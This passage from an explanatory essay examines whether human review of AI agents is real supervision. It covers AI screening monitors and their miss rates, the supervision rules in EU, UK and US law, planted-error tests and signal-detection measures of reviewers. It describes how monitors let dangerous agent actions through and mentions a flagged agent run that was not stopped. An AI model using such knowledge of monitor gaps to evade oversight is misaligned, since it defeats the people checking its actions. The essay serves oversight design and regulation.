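12 × *s* × *c*

wrong actions a day. Her skill makes no difference to the wrong actions that never reach her.

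| Share of wrong actions passed on (*s*) | Wrong actions she sees | Get through if she stops 60% | Get through if she stops 90% | Get through if she stops all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (no better than chance) | 0.6 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| 19% | 2.3 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 9.7 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 83% | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The 19% and 83% come from the ambiguous requests and Anthropic's 52 real cases, which both involved code, so they only illustrate the range. Training her to stop 90% instead of 60% prevents three more mistakes a day with the better screen, but fewer than one with the worse screen.

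If the employee clicks through all 1,200 proposals and catches 40% of the mistakes, she stops 4.8 of the 12. If she stops 90% of the mistakes she sees after an AI screen, the screen has to pass on more than 44% of all the mistakes for her to stop more than that. A company that buys a screen therefore needs to know its miss rate to tell whether its employee is supervising better or worse with it.

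How the company sets the screen also matters. Auto mode's quick first check let through only 6.6% of the 52 real cases, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. At those rates it would send the employee about 112 proposals a day, including 11 of the 12 wrong ones, and she would have just over four minutes for each. Anthropic has a model review the blocked actions instead, which removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. With both checks, the screen would block about 15 of the office agent's actions a day. A person is brought in only after 20 blocks, after three in a row, or when the agent asks, so the employee might see nothing all day.

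Her attention to the other 1,140 is also likely to suffer, even if she can read them. The radiologists in Taib and colleagues' study caught far fewer of the cancers their tool had missed than when they read the scans unaided.

### Does the supervisor have to be a person?

Most of the laws on supervision refer to a human, in slightly different words. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that "natural persons", meaning humans rather than companies, be able to oversee high-risk systems. Colorado requires a designated "individual", and SB 53 refers to "human" oversight. An AI screen is software, so it cannot be the supervisor under any of these laws. It is harder to say whether a person who sets up the screen and audits its work is supervising the agent through it.

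Article 14 leaves the most room for another AI system to do part of the supervising. It allows providers to build oversight measures into the system, and an AI screen that alerts a person to odd behaviour could be one. But people must be able to oversee systems "during the period in which they are in use", so setting up the screen beforehand is not enough. The overseer must also be able to override the system "in any particular situation", which is difficult if she never learns of the situation. Someone who audits the screen while the agent is running, can look at any action and can stop the agent has a reasonable claim to satisfy the text. A screen could not replace either of the two people who must confirm a biometric match.

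The *Human oversight guideline* (2025), non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, supports this reading. It accepts that human intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. But it says the transfer of control to an AI system "cannot be total", and that the less oversight a person can exercise, the more demanding the other checks must be. It doesn't discuss screening models.

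A company can't avoid these duties by having a reviewer or a screen. The European Commission's draft guidelines say that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system?* (2026). An agent that sifts CVs is therefore high-risk no matter who checks its work.

British data-protection guidance is much less favourable to an employee who supervises through a screen. Under the ICO's draft, neither design work nor spot checks count as meaningful involvement, so setting up the screen or auditing a sample of its decisions would not be enough. If she audits 20 of the 1,140 actions the screen lets through each day, she reads fewer than 2% of them. No human was involved in a rejection that the screen let through, even if the employee spent eight minutes studying the next applicant's case.

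The draft does allow software to apply a rule that a person has set. If a business decides which payment cards it accepts and software applies that rule, the ICO regards the decision as the human's. A manager could likewise set a fixed rule that the agent must send every rejection to the employee. That rule would be the manager's own decision, and a person would consider each rejection. A screening system that judges which rejections look doubtful is closer to the draft's lettings platform, whose software evaluates people's histories and makes the decision.

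If "human" in SB 53 applied only to "oversight" and not to the other two nouns in the list, supervision by another AI model would take a cyberattack outside the clause. That reading is weak for the same reason that "meaningful" probably applies to all three nouns. It would also let a developer escape the clause by running a monitor like the one that flagged OpenAI's agents on 27 June, even though its alert did not stop the run. There is a better argument for counting a person who sets up an AI screen and audits it, because "oversight" ordinarily includes supervising at a distance. Whether her oversight was meaningful would depend on what the screen was likely to pass on to her.

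People who define control as a system's responsiveness to human reasons would accept her as a supervisor more readily than the ICO does. They would count the screen as part of the system, test whether the whole system responds to the right considerations, and ask whether she understands the screen well enough to take responsibility for what it misses. Formalists would accept her as the supervisor only of the actions she clicked on. This is closer to the ICO's result, but they would not ask whether she had read those actions.

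No regulator appears to have said whether setting up and auditing a screening model counts as supervising the agent behind it. The ICO has the most obvious opportunity to do so because, according to Edwin Coe, it must also produce a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Colorado's attorney general could also address this in the state's rules on human review, but only for reviews that people request after a refusal.

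## How a regulator or court could test whether supervision is real

However a statute defines supervision, the company holds nearly all the evidence of whether it supervised its AI, and some of that evidence would look the same if nobody had reviewed anything. A regulator or court could examine, roughly from weakest to strongest evidence, job descriptions and training records, approval logs, the time spent on each item, override rates, and the results of planting known errors in the reviewer's queue.

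### Paperwork, logs and timings

A job description shows that the company gave the reviewer authority on paper, and a training record shows that she attended a course. These documents matter most when they are missing, because a company with neither can hardly claim that its reviewer was competent to change a decision. A lawyer may learn more by questioning the reviewer. According to Data Protection Report, the ICO wanted training to give reviewers a sense of how often the system could be wrong, so she should be able to say roughly how often that is.

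Companies' general statements about supervision prove even less. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites research in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. It also infers that the many organisations calling their systems "decision support" keep some human involvement. The ICO's own work on recruitment gives reason to doubt this, since most employers in that work also thought their tools only supported human decisions.

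An approval log shows who clicked and when. Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI's confident recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that she overrode it, but it may not be able to show what was on her screen, what confidence level the system displayed, which version of the model she was using, or whether she could still have changed the outcome. Another contributor, Royce Priem, replied that nobody can reconstruct some of these facts afterwards, so the system has to record them at the time. Both contributors are giving personal opinions, and Phiri promotes a framework for keeping such records, but the point is sound. To know whether the office employee saw a delivery note, a court needs a record of what was on her screen.

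Even a complete record shows only what the supervisor could have known. Zhu and Cai similarly warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

Review times are a good way to expose sham review, as Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds did. A court should look at how the times vary as well as the average. An employee who spends eight seconds on a calendar invitation and four minutes on a contract is probably reading both, whereas one who spends 24 seconds on each is probably working at a fixed pace.

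### Why override rates mislead

Regulators often look at how frequently reviewers disagree with the system. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool, but also raises questions about whether the officers were exercising their own judgement.

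The figure is as ambiguous as any other approval rate, and mistaken refusals make it more so. Suppose a share *e* of proposals are wrong, the reviewer stops a share *c* of the wrong ones, and she also refuses a share *f* of the correct ones by mistake. Her override rate is then

*r* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The table applies this to two companies whose agents each make 1,200 proposals a day. Both reviewers wrongly refuse 1% of correct proposals.

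| | Agent wrong 2% of the time, reviewer stops 50% | Agent wrong 1% of the time, reviewer stops 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 24 | 12 |
| Wrong proposals stopped | 12 | 11.9 |
| Correct proposals refused | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Override rate | 1.98% | 1.98% |
| Wrong actions that go ahead | 12 | 0.1 |

Over a year of 250 working days, about 3,000 wrong actions go ahead at one company and 30 at the other, but their override rates are identical. Checking every refusal would do little to tell the companies apart, because about half the refusals at each would turn out to be right.

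The companies differ in how many of the approved actions are wrong, about 1% at the first and 0.01% at the second. An auditor who carefully rechecked 300 randomly chosen approved actions would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake at the first company, and would probably find none at the second. At three minutes each, that takes 15 hours. The EDPS points out that such sampling happens after the decisions have taken effect, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may never learn of an error. These are serious objections to replacing supervision with sampling, but they matter less when sampling is used to measure supervision.

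### Planted errors

Airports use a more direct method. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts realistic but fake threats, at unpredictable intervals, into the X-ray images that security staff are screening. If a screener misses one, the system alerts her. The software lets the airport measure her performance and gives her practice at finding threats she might otherwise never see.

A company could do the same with an agent's proposals. It could plant a proposal to pay for goods that never arrived, or to reject an applicant whom experienced recruiters had agreed to interview, and record whether the reviewer stopped it. The test is safe only if the company's system can cancel the planted action after the reviewer approves it.

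The number of planted errors needed depends on the catch rate the company wants to prove. If a reviewer's true catch rate is *c*, and each planted error is an independent test, the chance that she stops all *n* of them is *c*ⁿ. At a catch rate of 90%, she would stop 29 in a row only 4.7% of the time, so stopping all 29 is good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that her catch rate is above 90%. Showing a catch rate above 95% takes 59 planted errors with no misses, and above 99% takes 299.

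Most good reviewers would fail a test that requires a perfect score. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors would catch all 29 only about 23% of the time. Allowing one miss in 46 provides the same assurance, but this reviewer would still fail about two times in three. To prove a catch rate of 90%, a company needs either a reviewer who is much better than that or a much larger test.

Exposing a bad reviewer is far easier than confirming a good one. Suppose a regulator plants 10 errors and the reviewer catches two. If her true catch rate were 60%, she would catch two or fewer only about 1% of the time. A court could reasonably conclude from an afternoon's test that she was rubber-stamping, but not from a single missed error.

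The planted errors also have to be rare, because people find things more easily when they are common. If the company put 29 into one day's queue, the share of wrong proposals would rise from 1% to more than 3%. Planting two a day would barely change the share, and a test of 29 would then take three weeks.

The results make the override rate useful too. Once a company knows *c* and *f*, it can rearrange the earlier formula to estimate how often the agent is wrong:

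*e* = (*r* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*).

This is 2% for the first company in the table (0.98% divided by 49%) and 1% for the second (0.98% divided by 98%).

The method is weaker for errors that can't be seen in any single proposal. A planted invoice doesn't test whether the employee would notice that the agent had overlooked an urgent complaint, or that it kept refusing meetings with students. A tester could plant a pattern of errors over several weeks, but would get only one result.

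### Telling good from bad, and being ready to object

A reviewer who refuses every proposal will catch every planted error, so the test also has to count the correct proposals she refuses. Psychologists use both counts in signal detection theory, which describes how well people distinguish a signal, such as a faint tone, from background noise.

The theory gives each reviewer two numbers. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well she tells wrong proposals from correct ones. The criterion measures how much evidence she needs before she objects. If *H* is the share of wrong proposals that she refuses, *F* the share of correct ones that she refuses, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

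*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and criterion = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

A lower criterion means that she is readier to object.

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals refused | Correct proposals refused | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects only when sure | 50% | 1% | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Same ability, told to refuse if in doubt | 85% | 10% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Much better at spotting mistakes | 99% | 1% | 4.7 | 0 |
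| Refuses every other proposal unread | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The first and last reviewers have the same catch rate, although only one of them reads the proposals. The company can also raise the first reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 85% by telling her to refuse when in doubt, without making her any better at judging. She would then refuse about 119 correct proposals a day out of 1,200.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who oversee AI, covering unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. They define oversight as effective if it reliably reduces the risks of using the system. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) builds on their work to argue that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, hide how a system's design can change how much evidence users want before they decide. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026),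 which tests language models as reviewers, notes that a reviewer's accuracy can change because it has become better at telling good outputs from bad ones or because it has become more suspicious; these two causes call for different remedies.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for cues, which a person may miss through lack of attention, motivation or training. The office employee may have no cue to find. If her screen doesn't show whether the goods arrived, her sensitivity to false invoices will be close to zero however hard she concentrates. The company should change the screen before it blames her.

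The law should not simply reward readiness to object. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a neutral reviewer does best when she and the AI are about equally accurate, while a tendency to accept its advice helps when the AI is more accurate. But accuracy counts every mistake equally. For an action that could do irreversible harm, a regulator might gladly accept 100 needless refusals to prevent one mistake. So it would have to set two figures for each kind of action, a minimum catch rate and a maximum rate of wrongful refusals. (Expert witnesses would need to define their terms, because a negative criterion in *Beyond Accuracy* means a tendency to reject, and in *Beyond AI advice* a tendency to accept.)

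### What regulators ask organisations to record

The ICO's *Human review* gives the most concrete list of ways organisations can meet the regulator's expectations. They should log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons, and record what reviewers considered when making decisions. A written test plan should state the sampling method, sample size and target accuracy, and senior managers should see the test results. Reviewers should have a manageable caseload, although the ICO gives no number.

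The ICO also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that the reviewer's input is meaningful. This is the closest the ICO's advice comes to planting errors, but the ICO lists it only as an option and doesn't make clear how it would work.

The EDPS wants regular external audits of the operators as well as the software. Auditors should examine whether operators rely uncritically on the system, whether they should record their own view before seeing its output, whether they have enough time and information, and whether the organisation encourages them to challenge the system. The EDPS also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations publish the results of their tests of human oversight and disclose whether that oversight itself relies on AI. Anthropic partly does this by publishing error rates for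 auto mode. The EDPS says its paper does not interpret the law.

*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data-protection authority (AP), uses examples to explain what can make human intervention meaningful. It also lists questions for organisations, such as whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and whether they can correct its data, but it isn't intended as a checklist. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee for clocking in late, and a reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment. In another, a company that handles insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. The second example suggests checking what managers have told reviewers to do, which approval logs don't show. The AP published its final guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection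 Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

The EU's AI Act is more specific about logs than about the quality of supervision. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the log must identify the people who verified each match, but it need not show how. Technical standards could add more, but the European ones are unfinished. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect compliance testing to fall somewhere between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has a stop button and whether somebody has told her about automation bias. An experiment would measure whether she finds the system's errors while monitoring it for a set period. They suggest starting with the checklist and experimenting when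 its results are unclear.

### Gaming, cost and privacy

A company can improve its results on any measure of supervision without supervising better. If regulators measure time per item, the employee can leave each proposal open while she reads the news. If they count overrides, she can refuse a few harmless bookings a day. Planted errors are harder to game, but a company could plant only obvious ones, such as a million-dollar payment for stationery, or reuse one fictional supplier until she recognised the name. An outside tester could prevent much of this by writing the errors, basing them on real past mistakes and choosing when to insert them.

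Reviewers who know that tests occur may pay more attention. That isn't a flaw if the testing is permanent, because the extra attention then continues every day. A test that runs for one announced week a year would measure only how reviewers behave during that week.

The test takes little of the employee's time, but somebody has to write convincing errors. If each takes half an hour, writing 59 takes about 30 hours and costs $900 at the $30 an hour assumed earlier for the employee, which is small compared with her annual pay of about $60,000. Designing the test is harder. Langer and colleagues write that experiments on oversight need people with a background in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results may not transfer between settings, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the experiments as staff and software change. They worry that uncertainty about the rules will burden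 small firms most. Planted errors also don't suit a manager who approves five large plans a year, because the fake plans would outnumber the real ones. To judge that manager's supervision, a court would have to rely on a detailed record of each decision.

Measuring supervision creates a record of each reviewer's clicks, timing and missed errors. An employer could use it to rank reviewers or dismiss the slowest, which would push the rest to hurry. It could also use the record to blame a reviewer for an accident. The EDPS warns against using supervisors as scapegoats and wants investigators to ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. A law could require companies to tell staff that planted errors exist and to report catch rates to the regulator by team instead of by individual. It could also bar companies from disciplining anyone over the results. These protections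 would make the results slightly less accurate, because a team's average can hide a reviewer who reads nothing.

### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof often matters more than the test. Someone who relies on an exception usually has to prove that it applies. A company that says its loan decisions fall outside Article 22 because a human made them is in much the same position, and the GDPR in any case requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed.

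Under SB 53, by contrast, the absence of meaningful human oversight is part of the definition of a catastrophic risk, so California's attorney general would normally have to prove it. That is difficult when the only records belong to the agent's developer.

The EDPS recommends a "presumption of automation by default" where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations. As a precaution, it says companies should treat such a system as if it were acting by itself and build in effective oversight. A legislature could turn this presumption into a rule of evidence. For example, if a claimant showed that one person had approved 1,200 proposals in eight hours, the court would treat the decisions as automated unless the company proved otherwise.

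This could be unfair to a small company that reviewed every case carefully but kept poor records. But the alternative is to let companies explain themselves afterwards, and Langer and colleagues point out that a company could justify any approach to oversight in hindsight as the "best possible" one. Requiring an outward sign of trouble before the burden shifts would protect most careful firms.

### A sample definition

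A statute could combine these tests as follows.

1. An action by an AI system is supervised if the company using the system proves that:
   - (a) a named person approved the action before it took effect, or could see it and stop or reverse it before it did lasting harm;
   - (b) that person had the information, training, authority and time to judge whether the action was right;
   - (c) before the system acted, someone who understood its limits had recorded what it should and should not do, and had agreed to answer for the results; and
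   - (d) within the past year, errors planted in ordinary work showed that the people and software checking the system stopped at least the required share of wrong actions of that kind, and refused no more than the permitted share of correct ones.
2. The rules on autonomous AI do not apply to a supervised action.

The regulator would set the shares in clause (d), requiring a lower catch rate for hotel bookings than for payments. If a company took too few actions to test, the company could rely on records made at the time that showed what the reviewer saw and the reasons for her decisions.

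The office company would satisfy the first half of clause (a) for every action, because the employee clicks on each. It would fail clause (b) for job applications and probably for most invoices, because 24 seconds is too little time to judge them. Finding out whether it would pass clause (d) for the bookings would require planting errors.

People who think one human approval is enough would keep the first half of clause (a) and delete (b), (c) and (d). They would object most to (d), because a test in December might show that a company's system had been unsupervised since the summer. Those who want the reviewer to judge and change the outcome would delete the second half of (a), because an applicant's rejection is not a human decision if nobody read it. They would also want (b) to require that the reviewer used her judgement and could correct a proposal as well as refuse it.

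Those who define supervision as watching the agent and being able to stop it would remove (b), at least where it requires enough time to judge every action, because that brings back the work the agent was meant to save. They could accept (d), which would show whether the watcher notices anything. Those who define control as responsiveness to human reasons would remove (a). They would expand (c) to make the company also show that the agent behaves differently when the facts behind those reasons change, as in the test with and without a delivery note.

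Sceptics would delete paragraph 2, which gives companies a reason to appear to supervise. They could keep (d) as a condition for using any high-stakes system that depends on a human reviewer. A company would then have to pass the test before running the agent, and passing would not exempt it from anything.
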